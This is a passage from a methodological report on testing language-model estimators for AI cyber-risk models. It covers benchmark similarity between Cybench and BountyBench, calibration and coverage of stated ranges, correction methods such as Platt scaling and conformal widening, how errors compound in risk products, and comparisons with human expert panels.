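These measures can give different results. BountyBench's exploitation and patching tasks use the same vulnerabilities, so by most of these measures patching is more similar to exploitation than Cybench is.

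| Measure | Cybench and BountyBench exploitation | BountyBench exploitation and patching |
|---|---|---|
| Shared skills | Partial | Partial |
| Format and scoring | Similar | Nearly the same |
| Realism | Different features | Nearly the same |
| Item overlap | Probably none | The same 40 vulnerabilities |
| Score correlation | Too few agents to tell | Two agents with the same language model swap places |

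The last entry refers to C-Agent and Claude Code, both built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. C-Agent did somewhat better on exploitation, but Claude Code did much better on patching. An agent's exploitation score is a poor guide to its patching score, so predicting one from the other is harder than an experimenter who chose the pair for its complete item overlap would expect.

### How much benchmarks in one field differ

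Qian and colleagues sort their 15 benchmarks into three fields of five. They calculate Kendall's *τ* for every pair within a field to measure how closely the two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models.

| Field | Lowest *τ* | Highest *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.62 (AIME 2024 and AMC 22–24) | 0.99 (OlympiadBench and OmniMath) |
| General reasoning | 0.56 (DROP and CommonsenseQA) | 0.85 (DROP and BBH) |
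| Knowledge and understanding | 0.43 (IFBench and MMLU-Pro) | 0.80 (EQ-Bench with IFEval and with SuperGPQA) |

Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0.99 means that two benchmarks rank almost every pair of models the same way. At 0.62 they rank about 19% of pairs in opposite orders, and at 0.43 about 28%. A second mathematics benchmark can therefore be almost the same test as the first or a considerably different one.

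Benchmarks with similar descriptions aren't always more strongly correlated. EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, and SuperGPQA, which asks graduate-level questions from many disciplines, have a *τ* of 0.80. IFEval and IFBench both test how well a model follows instructions, but their *τ* is lower, at 0.75.

However, the correlations that Qian and colleagues report do not match the scores they list for the 11 models. Calculated from those scores, *τ* is 0.96 instead of the reported 0.69 for SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both test academic knowledge. This is the highest correlation in their field, as one would expect. EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, still correlates with SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions (0.85) as closely as the two instruction tests correlate with each other (0.84).

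All these figures are rough because they are based on only 11 models. Qian and colleagues also calculate each benchmark's average correlation with the others in its field, and the 95% intervals for these averages are typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide. The interval for IFBench runs from 0.22 to 0.80.

Rank correlation also ignores differences in difficulty. MATH-500 and AMC 22–24 have a reported *τ* of 0.88, but every model scored lower on AMC, so using a model's MATH-500 score as the prediction for AMC misses by 31.5 points on average. Subtracting that gap from each MATH-500 score reduces the error to about 4 points. An estimator could therefore be off by 30 points on an otherwise easy prediction if it doesn't account for how much harder AMC is. Experimenters should report the difference in average scores alongside the correlation.

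### A series of tests within cybersecurity

A series for cyber risk models could start with the same benchmark and move away from it in stages.

| What the estimator predicts | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent on the same benchmark | GPT-4o's hidden Cybench score | Lorenz and Fritz: average miss of 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 |
| Another task type | Patching on BountyBench, from detection and exploitation | Lorenz and Fritz, in part |
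| Another benchmark of the same format | NYU CTF Bench, also capture-the-flag tasks, from Cybench | None by Lorenz and Fritz or SaferAI |
| A benchmark of another format | BountyBench patching, from Cybench | SaferAI checked consistency only, without true values |
| A measured result outside any benchmark | Success rates of people attacking a test network with and without AI | None by Lorenz and Fritz or SaferAI |

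The test across task types is only partial because the estimators had the other agents' patching scores when they predicted a hidden one. A full test would hide every patching score.

SaferAI did not grade its tests by how similar the benchmarks were, and none of the tests compared predicted benchmark scores with actual ones, so they provide no prediction errors for this table. Murray and colleagues do call for tests in settings where the true values are available.

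The 4.5-point error is also a misleading starting point for the series, because GPT-5.1 had 19 other agents' results on Cybench. Without such results, the error in later tests would probably rise even if similarity made no difference. The experimenter should therefore give the estimator the same number of reference results on the target benchmark in every test, ideally one from a weak agent, like the baseline in a risk question.

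The most similar benchmarks possible are two random halves of the same one. The experimenter could state an agent's score on one half and ask the language model for the agent's score on the other. This needs a large benchmark, because the two scores will differ by chance. If an agent solves half of Cybench's 40 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If it solves half of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points.

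Errors in percentage points are hard to compare across targets. On BountyBench's detection tasks, where every agent scored low, anyone who guesses a low number will have a small error. A fairer measure is the share of a simple method's error that the estimator removes:

skill = 1 − (estimator's average miss) / (simple method's average miss)

GPT-5.1's skill on Cybench, measured relative to guessing the average score, was 0.78, while GPT-5's was 0.31 when Park and colleagues gave it only descriptions of the tasks. The experimenter should also use several targets at each stage and report whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low, which skill doesn't measure.

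Some evaluations fall between ordinary benchmarks and real attacks, such as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a longer attack. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, says the organisation is working on adding these to its risk models, along with incident data and analysis of agents' transcripts. A cyber range could be another stage in the series.

The risk factors also differ in how closely they resemble a benchmark. Breaking into a company through a flaw in its public website resembles BountyBench's exploitation tasks, but tricking an employee into revealing a password resembles neither BountyBench nor Cybench. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for such social engineering, so their models use the same two benchmarks for those steps. A good result at one stage of the series would therefore support the estimates for website flaws more than those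 for social engineering.

SaferAI's human experts may have been responding to such differences. From the easiest task to the hardest, their uplift estimates rose more steeply for risk factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to its risk factors than Cybench is to its own. But the five BountyBench tasks may also span a wider range of difficulty, which would produce the same pattern, so this steepness is not a reliable measure of similarity.

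### Does calibration hold on a second benchmark?

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that is a conventional statistical program rather than a language model. The program follows an agent's work on a task and predicts success or failure as soon as it is at least 95% confident, so that testers can stop the run early and save money.

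Cao first used ten agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The program learned from nine agents and made predictions for the tenth. Over all ten agents, its confidence in success was only 1.9 points too high on average. When it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, however, its confidence averaged 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. A gap of about 14 points remained after Cao corrected for the difference between GPT-5 mini's overall success rate and that of the other agents. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap of 11 points. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the sample of tasks and the confidence threshold.

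Cao then looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. The program's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, so no error could be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 45 predictions of failure with a gap of 6.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −10.9 to 25.6. Cao concludes that the evidence is insufficient to say that the errors extend to a second benchmark. The evidence also doesn't show that they are absent there.

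Cao retrained the program on TerminalBench, so the experiment tests whether the same agents cause the same errors again, not whether a calibration fitted on one benchmark holds on another. After retraining, the program's failure predictions had a median gap of only about 1 point across 27 models. But a risk modeller has no measured outcomes to retrain on, and this figure also includes a correction based on each model's actual success rate, which nobody knows in advance.

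A study of individual answers shows how calibration could fail to carry over even within the same subject. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) adjusted estimates of how likely an answer from the language model Qwen3-8B is to be correct. They first corrected the estimates separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers with an estimated probability of 70–80%, the estimates looked well calibrated, averaging 76.1% against an actual accuracy of 74.7%.

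This agreement came from two opposite errors that cancelled out. Answers were correct 50.0% of the time when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, and 90.6% of the time otherwise. The average estimate was about 76% in both groups. The overall accuracy implies that about four in ten answers were in the less accurate group. If a second computer-security benchmark had harder questions that put eight in ten answers in that group, accuracy would be about 58%, and estimates that looked well calibrated on the first benchmark would be 18 points too high.

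Fedorova and colleagues also tried correcting the estimates using only features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. This improved calibration across topics, so at least for this model, the way it reached an answer gave information about its errors beyond what the question's subject gave. An experimenter grading the similarity of two cyber benchmarks should therefore compare the kind of reasoning the tasks require, such as the number of dependent steps, as well as their subject.

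### Is the order meaningful?

Correlation between benchmark scores may reflect little more than general capability. The models that Qian and colleagues tested range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a much larger model tends to do better on almost any test. Scores on two unrelated benchmarks could therefore correlate highly.

Comparing only models of similar ability reduces this problem. Among the six models with the highest SuperGPQA scores, *τ* between SuperGPQA and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, is 0.47, compared with 0.85 among all 11. Between SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both test knowledge, it drops only from 0.96 to 0.87. Six models are too few to be sure, but this is what one would expect if general capability accounted for much of the correlation between SuperGPQA and EQ-Bench. With more agents, an experimenter could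 subtract the score that the general factor predicts for each agent and correlate what is left.

There is also evidence that benchmarks can correlate strongly without measuring a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It reports that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, but it also found three separate factors, including how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is. General capability helps predict success at an attack step if that success also depends on it, but it becomes misleading when something else matters more, as the agent software did in BountyBench's patching tasks.

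Field names are also a poor basis for the order. Qian and colleagues put ARC, a set of science questions, under general reasoning and SuperGPQA under knowledge. I calculated a *τ* of 0.82 between these two from the listed scores, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 between SuperGPQA and the two instruction tests in its own field. "Cybersecurity" is at least as broad a field, since it includes breaking ciphers, repairing code and deceiving employees. Instead of relying on these labels, an experimenter can compare the tasks themselves and report the result for each pair of benchmarks. If different measures of similarity produce different orders, the experimenter can check whether the error grows along all of them.

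The hardest problem is that a trend over a few tests may not continue. The tests have an order but no fixed distances between them, so we can't tell from errors of 5, 8 and 12 points at three successive stages whether the next error will be 16 points or 40. A later stage can also introduce a new difficulty, such as a defender who notices the attack and shuts down the network.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises the related concern that language models used as estimators have the same basic architectures as the systems they assess. According to the report, this circularity is most serious where little outside data exists to check the estimates against. If an estimator overrates what language models can do, measured scores will reveal the mistake on a benchmark, but there is no comparable check for a real attack step.

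The series is therefore more useful for finding bad estimators than for certifying good ones. If an estimator can't beat a simple guess when it predicts BountyBench from Cybench, we have little reason to trust its estimates for a ransomware attack. Low error at every stage is encouraging, especially if the series includes several targets at each stage and at least one result from outside any benchmark.

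## Stated ranges, correction and the effect of errors on total risk

The tests described so far compare an estimator's best guesses with measured results. A risk model also uses the range the estimator gives around each guess, and it multiplies many of these estimates together. The frontier estimators' best guesses of hidden scores were reasonably well calibrated, but their ranges could still be too narrow, and small errors in the individual estimates can produce a large error in the total risk.

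### Turning a range into a distribution

Suppose an expert thinks that 10 groups most likely carry out a certain attack, and is sure that the number lies between 5 and 60. SaferAI's models represent such a quantity by a PERT distribution, a curve that starts at a lowest value *a*, peaks at the most likely value *m* and ends at a highest value *b*. Its average is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

which is 17.5 groups here. Murray and colleagues point out that people who give a best guess tend to report the peak of what they believe, not the average. Expected damage is an average, so multiplying best guesses can badly understate it. With two independent factors of this shape, the best guesses multiply to 100 and the averages to about 306.

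The modellers use a beta distribution for probabilities because a probability can't exceed 100%. Its height at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*α*−1) × (1 − *x*)^(*β*−1) between 0 and 1. Suppose the best guess is 30%, with 80% confidence that the true value lies between 20% and 45%. A program searches for the *α* and *β* that fit these numbers. Setting *α* to 7 and *β* to 15 puts the peak at 30% and about 80% of the area between the two bounds. For PERT curves, the program searches for *a* and *b* instead, because an expert's "highest plausible value" is rarely an absolute limit.

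The model then draws values from these curves in thousands of runs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a common way to handle scarce data.

Because the average depends on the range, a badly chosen range changes the expected damage as well as the uncertainty around it. Suppose an estimator raises the best guess for the number of groups from 10 to 12 to account for AI, but gives a narrow range of 8 to 18. The average falls from 17.5 to 12.3, so AI reduces the number of attackers in the model, even though the estimator expected AI to increase it.

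Something like this happened in two of the nine scenarios in SaferAI's models, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, where the expected damage with the AI of the time came out below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this to arguments in the estimator's output that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and to its ranges, which were often much narrower and more symmetric than the lopsided baseline ranges it had been shown.

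### How often the ranges contain the truth

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. If an estimator gives many 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the true value.

In the held-out predictions of Lorenz and Fritz, the personas' ranges contained the actual score in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These "plausibility ranges" had no fixed probability, so there is no exact target for their coverage, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. Noise in the scores also lowers these percentages. If an agent's true success rate is 50% and the estimator gives a range of 45 to 55%, the measured score on a 40-task benchmark would fall inside that range only 57% of the time. Even so, a modeller who treated ranges with 39% coverage as nearly certain bounds would greatly understate the uncertainty.

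Other studies set an explicit target for how often a model's ranges should contain the true answer. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about future events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of older news articles. None reached 90%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, did so 61.5% of the time. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so the models of late 2026 may come closer to 90%.

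Coverage was much lower for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% for answers above 100,000. This suggests that their stated ranges may be too unreliable for risk factors that can take large values, such as damage in dollars.

Coverage also depended on the wording of the request. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90% target, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. SaferAI's procedure for human experts also leaves the level open, but then asks them how confident they are in the range. If an estimator also states its confidence and correctly reports 70%, the narrower range does no harm, because the fitting program will spread the curve further beyond it.

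An estimator may also fail to widen its ranges when the target confidence rises. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. Across the three small commercial models in the study, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time on average.

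If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the best guess, a stated 90% range that contains the truth only 75% of the time would need to be about 1.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. A range that contains the truth 65% of the time would need to be about 1.8 times as wide.

Coverage alone would reward an estimator for giving enormous ranges, so both studies also use the Winkler score, which penalises width and misses together. For a range from *l* to *u* with target coverage 1 − *α*, it is

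score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the range to the truth)

and lower is better. With a 90% target, each unit outside the range costs 20. If the truth is 33, a range of 20 to 30 scores 10 + 60 = 70, while a range of 15 to 35 scores only 20.

### Full distributions over statistics that can be checked

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for whole distributions, which are closer to what a risk model needs. The models estimated 178 statistics from three databases covering American salaries, company finances and public health. Most of the statistics were restricted by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Its value can be calculated from the database but is unlikely to appear in any text the models trained on.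 Each model chose a type of distribution, such as beta or normal, and set its parameters.

Renda and colleagues compared each model's estimate with one based on a few random records from the same database. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. It was closer than an estimate from thirty records for 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. The researchers say a model's distribution is worth about five samples.

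That is not much, but it can help when combined with data. In each database, updating o4-mini's distribution with five records beat using the five records alone in about 70% of cases. The same could apply to a risk factor with a few recorded incidents, provided the distribution isn't too narrow. In the beta example above, with *α* = 7 and *β* = 15, six successes in ten observed attempts would raise the average from 32% to 41%. With *α* = 70 and *β* = 150, the curve has the same average but is much narrower, and the same evidence would raise the average only to 33%.

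The distributions were not well calibrated. If we divide each one into four equally probable parts, the true value should fall in each part a quarter of the time. For every family of models, it fell in the lowest part too often, so the models tended to overestimate. Renda and colleagues also found that the distributions were too narrow for company finances and health but too wide for salaries. A model's stated uncertainty was a good indicator of its accuracy in health, but not reliably in company finances or salaries. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

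The models were from 2025 or earlier and received no reference value, whereas an estimator in a risk model sees the baseline. Even so, the difference between fields is a reason not to apply one correction to every factor, since widening all ranges would have made the salary estimates worse.

### Ranges, personas and base models

A panel of language models gives three indications of how uncertain an estimate is: the range each persona states, the spread between personas' best guesses on the same language model, and the spread between *base models* (the underlying language models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1).

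Lorenz and Fritz compared the two kinds of spread when they repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with language models. All figures are in percentage points.

| Average difference per question | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same base model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different base models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Discussion almost eliminated the differences between personas, but it added no outside evidence, so the agreement afterwards doesn't justify more confidence. Discussion can even suppress a correct answer. In a question about ransom payments, four of the five Claude personas misread which payments to average. The fifth read the question as intended but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were lower.

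Personas also seem to add little variety. In another study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the panel's average estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points.

Of the three, disagreement between base models deserves the most weight, because it is larger than the spread between personas and remains after discussion. It is still only a lower bound on the uncertainty, since language models train on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. The spread between personas before discussion can help show which questions are hardest, but its size means little, and the spread after discussion is best ignored. Stated ranges deserve weight only once someone has measured their coverage on similar questions. Benchmarks would allow a direct test of this ordering, by showing whether prediction errors are larger where the base models disagree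 more.

SaferAI's personas all run on one base model, so the distributions they produce leave out the most informative of the three. Murray and colleagues found that these personas varied less than the human experts and expressed uncertainty less consistently. The humans' distributions for total risk had heavier tails when the assumed AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems, while the estimator's distributions showed no clear pattern.

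The human ranges were uneven too. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

### Correcting estimates with known answers

If an estimator makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, we can measure the mistake on questions with known answers and adjust its other estimates. The usual method for probabilities is *Platt scaling*. It works on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

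corrected odds = e^*b* × (original odds)^*a*

An *a* below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, an *a* above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%, and *b* shifts them all up or down. Suppose events rated at 90% happened 75% of the time, and events rated at 10% happened 25% of the time. Odds of 9 to 1 should then have been 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 should have been 1 to 3. Taking the square root of the odds makes both corrections, so *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. The same correction changes an estimate of 80%, or 4 to 1, to 2 to 1, or 67%.

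Fezzi applied Platt scaling to the cancer-trial forecasts described earlier. One of her four models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the completion rate of older trials for every trial. Scaling improved the model's score to 0.148 by roughly replacing each 0 or 100 with the completion rate among trials given that answer. It did not improve how well the forecasts ranked the trials, as the AUC went from 0.767 to 0.755.

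Fezzi calculated the correction for each half of the trials from the other half, so no trial was used to correct its own forecast. But both halves came from the same pool, and the models remembered many of the trials. The result shows that the correction works when new cases resemble the old ones.

A correction borrowed from another setting can fail. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a fixed *a* of √3 from earlier work, on the theory that language models hedge too much. This turns a forecast of 80% into 92%. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Moving forecasts away from 50% did help in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), but DeepSeek's forecasts needed to move towards 50%, so the direction of the correction depends on the estimator and the questions.

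*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allows for differences between sources of questions by adding a separate offset for each source and penalizing large offsets. A source without known answers would get an offset of zero and therefore only the average correction, and most risk factors have no known answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses Platt scaling only to measure how much a correction could achieve, because applying it requires answers from the target field.

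For ranges, the corresponding method is *conformal* widening. It has three steps:

1. For each known case, measure how far the truth lies outside the range. If it lies inside, take the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With *n* cases and a target coverage *c*, pick the one in position *c*(*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

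Suppose an estimator has given ranges for nine known benchmark scores, and the sorted distances are −6, −4, −3, −1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 points. Only four of the nine ranges, those with negative distances, contained the true score. For a target of 80%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth distance is 7 points, so a new range of 30 to 40% becomes 23 to 47%. For a target of 95%, the position is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, so nine cases are too few. The 20 agents on Cybench would be just enough.

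When Epstein and colleagues applied this method to the order-of-magnitude puzzles, coverage came close to every target, and the Winkler score for the 99% ranges fell by more than half. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), a study of language models that grade texts, reports that combining the ranges of several models generally maintained or improved coverage.

The method guarantees its coverage only if the new case is *exchangeable* with the known ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that new questions come from the same pool as the old ones, when it bounds the gap between simulated and real survey answers. The paper's method also allows for noise in the known answers by using the largest error compatible with the data for each question. This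 would suit small benchmarks, where the published score is uncertain.

Conformal widening would produce a range for a step in a real attack, but its coverage would not be guaranteed, because such steps do not come from the same pool as Cybench scores. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists calibration against ground truth as an unresolved challenge for estimators.

Epstein and colleagues also suggest a correction that doesn't require questions with known answers. They suppose that a language model uses only a random part of the distribution it could have inferred, and so misses the extremes. To correct for this, one can ask the same question many times and, for a 90% range, take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. This should help when the answers vary between attempts, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

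### How errors multiply

In a product, what matters is the size of each error relative to the true value. If an estimator makes each of ten step probabilities 10% too high, the overall probability is too high by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

For example, ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of 10.7%. Raising each step's success rate to 88% increases the overall rate to 27.9%.

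Errors in different directions change the product much less. If five of the ten estimates are 10% too high and five are 10% too low, the product is only 5% too low. If each estimate is independently as likely to be 10% too high as 10% too low, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. A small but consistent bias is therefore worse for a risk model than larger errors that cancel.

This is also why Murray and colleagues take all the values in a simulation run from the same expert. Suppose one expert's estimates are 10% too high on all ten steps and another's are 10% too low. Runs that each use one expert's estimates give 2.6 or 0.35 times the true probability, and the gap between these results reflects how much the experts disagree. Runs that mixed their estimates would mostly give results much closer to the true probability, which would make the total look more certain than it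 is.

Benchmark tests usually measure error in percentage points, which can hide how large an error is relative to the probability being estimated. An error of 5 points, about average for GPT-5.1 on the three security benchmarks, is one tenth of a 50% step probability but half of a 10% step probability.

Uplift is the ratio of the value with AI to the baseline, so a constant bias would cancel if the same estimator supplied both. In SaferAI's models, however, the estimator supplies only the values with AI. If it overstated the probability of each of ten steps by 10%, AI would appear to multiply the success rate by 2.6 even if it made no difference. Comparing two levels of AI capability is safer, since the estimator supplies both values.

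The numbers of attackers and attempts can differ by far more than 10%. The table shows the median answers in the ransomware study for the most capable AI considered.

| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attempts per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | 4 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | 79 |

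With the same success rate and damage per success, a risk model that used Claude's estimate of attempts per year would give about 19 times as much damage as one that used GPT-5.1's. Averaging the two estimates would give about 83,000 attempts a year, which is about ten times GPT-5.1's figure and half of Claude's, so reporting both is more informative.

Murray and colleagues found that the four risk factors contribute similar amounts to the uncertainty in total risk. But for eight of the nine scenarios, their calculation relies on the ranges from a single base model. The 19-fold gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 suggests that, at high levels of AI capability, the number of attacks may contribute much more uncertainty than those ranges imply.

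## Agreement with human experts when no true value exists

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 give very different estimates of how many ransomware attacks a more capable AI would bring, and no data can show which is closer to the truth. For such quantities, researchers compare the estimator's answers with those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz give this comparison less weight than tests against known scores. They count agreement as supporting evidence but don't reject an estimator whose answers differ from the experts', because experts can be wrong.

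Let *t* be the unknown true value, *h* the experts' estimate and *e* the estimator's. The comparison measures only the gap between *e* and *h*, which gives a limit on the estimator's error:

|*e* − *t*| ≤ |*e* − *h*| + |*h* − *t*|

An estimator that is 5 points away from a panel of experts can have an error at most 5 points larger than the panel's. That is reassuring if the experts are off by 3 points, but much less so if they are off by 30.

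Language models learn from the same threat reports and articles that security specialists read, so the two may make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), in which language models score the political development of countries, likewise treats agreement between models trained on overlapping text as a sign of reliability, not accuracy.

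### Two human panels and one malware step

In SaferAI's pilot study, experts estimated the probability that a crime group with an AI's help would successfully develop and deploy malware. Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, A and B, to keep the discussions small. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with two language models, using panels of five personas. The pilot was published after both models' training cutoffs, so memorised answers can't explain the results.

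Averaged over the five benchmark tasks, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by only 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, mostly because Claude's estimates were higher.

GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one human group than the two groups were to each other. But the groups differ by 16.6 points, so at least one must be wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. If Group B is right, GPT-5.1 is off by at least 11.6 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by almost 30. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that disagreement between groups of experts makes the human reference uncertain.

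Group A thought that an AI that solves hard puzzles would help crime groups a great deal, because many of them have limited technical skills. Group B disagreed because it thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware work is messy, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. An estimator that matches Group A in effect favors its argument without any new evidence about which group is right.

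The 16.6-point gap is also an unreliable standard for comparison. From the third task on, Group A's figures come from three people and Group B's from two. Discussion within the groups also seems to have moved their estimates further apart. On the fourth task, the groups' average estimates were 52% and 34% before discussion and 58% and 33% after it.

Everyone knew the baseline of 25%, which makes some agreement easy. Someone who answered 25% for every task would differ from Group B by about 6 points, almost as little as GPT-5.1 differs from Group A. But the same answers would differ from Group A by about 23 points, so GPT-5.1's match with Group A reflects some judgement about the tasks.

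Part of the upward trend shared by the human participants and the personas may also come from the procedure. The tasks came in order of difficulty, which made some human participants feel drawn to raise their estimate each time. The personas could also see their own earlier answers.

The experts and the estimators disagreed most on the third task, "Unbreakable", in which the solver must get around a filter to run forbidden Python code. The two human groups averaged 30% and 39%, while the estimators' averages were between 51% and 61%. This task accounts for about half of GPT-5.1's total difference from Group A. Some experts suspected that the task takes humans a long time more because it is tedious than because it is difficult. Lorenz and Fritz suggest this may explain why the estimators gave higher figures.

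### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

SaferAI compared estimates from nine human experts with those from five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues report that the personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the personas' estimates were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

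Because of these shortfalls, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the estimator's. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that their estimator may systematically understate risk. They say this is consistent with earlier experiments by Quarks and others at SaferAI, in which the estimator resembled the more cautious human experts.

Agreement on probabilities was good partly because both sides saw the baseline and a probability can't rise above 100%. If a step has a baseline of 70% and the experts raise it to 80%, an estimator that repeated the baseline would be 12.5% below them, which is inside the 15% limit. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no fixed ceiling. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable.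 The comparison is therefore least informative about quantities, where a risk modeller most needs help.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models with six human experts on a security survey that asked for categories, multiple-choice answers or ratings. The experts' answers varied widely, the models matched them only weakly, and a model's own answers often changed between runs. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore ideas, not to replace real experts. Agreement may have been so much worse than in the risk studies partly because survey questions usually don't come with a baseline figure.

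When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated almost six times as many attackers as the human experts did for the most capable AI. The Claude model in SaferAI's study had given lower quantities than the same experts, although the procedures also differed, since SaferAI used one round of estimates and Lorenz and Fritz used two. Modellers therefore can't correct the estimates by assuming they are always too low.

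SaferAI's personas also varied less than its experts. This could reflect agreement, or the personas could be too similar to one another, which seems likelier given what Lorenz and Fritz found. On their measure of spread within a panel, the human experts scored 0.73 before discussion, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.49 and GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10. The nine human experts found these questions hard to agree on, so GPT-5.1's personas probably agreed so closely because they were all the same model. If so, five personas that land near the human median are closer to one independent confirmation than to five.

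The human answers also contain mistakes, and matching those mistakes would make an estimator worse. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

### When a harder task gets less uplift

SaferAI's estimator sometimes gave less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one. This contradicts its instructions to assume that an AI that solves a task can also solve all the easier ones. Total risk rose steadily with task difficulty when calculated from the human estimates, but went up and down when calculated from the estimator's.

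Murray and colleagues offer three explanations, two of which came up earlier. The estimator may respond to a task's relevance to the attack step, or its answers may reflect difficulty better than SaferAI's ranking does. Neither would make the lower answer correct, because the AI in the question can still solve the easier task as well. The third explanation is that the humans saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to arrange their answers in rising order. The difference could also be due to chance, since each persona answered only once.

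Lorenz and Fritz's results support the explanation about seeing everything together. Their personas could see their own earlier answers. For the size of ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz published every persona's first estimates at five levels of AI capability, for two base models and two wordings of the question. All 20 sequences of estimates rise at every step. This is only one risk factor, and SaferAI used a different base model, but the result suggests that an estimator produces a smooth curve when it can see its earlier answers.

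Human experts' estimates don't always rise either. In the pilot, two of the five experts who completed the exercise gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking about each level several times in fresh conversations:

- If chance is responsible, the reversals should disappear when the answers are averaged.
- If relevance is responsible, they should persist, but at different tasks for different attack steps.
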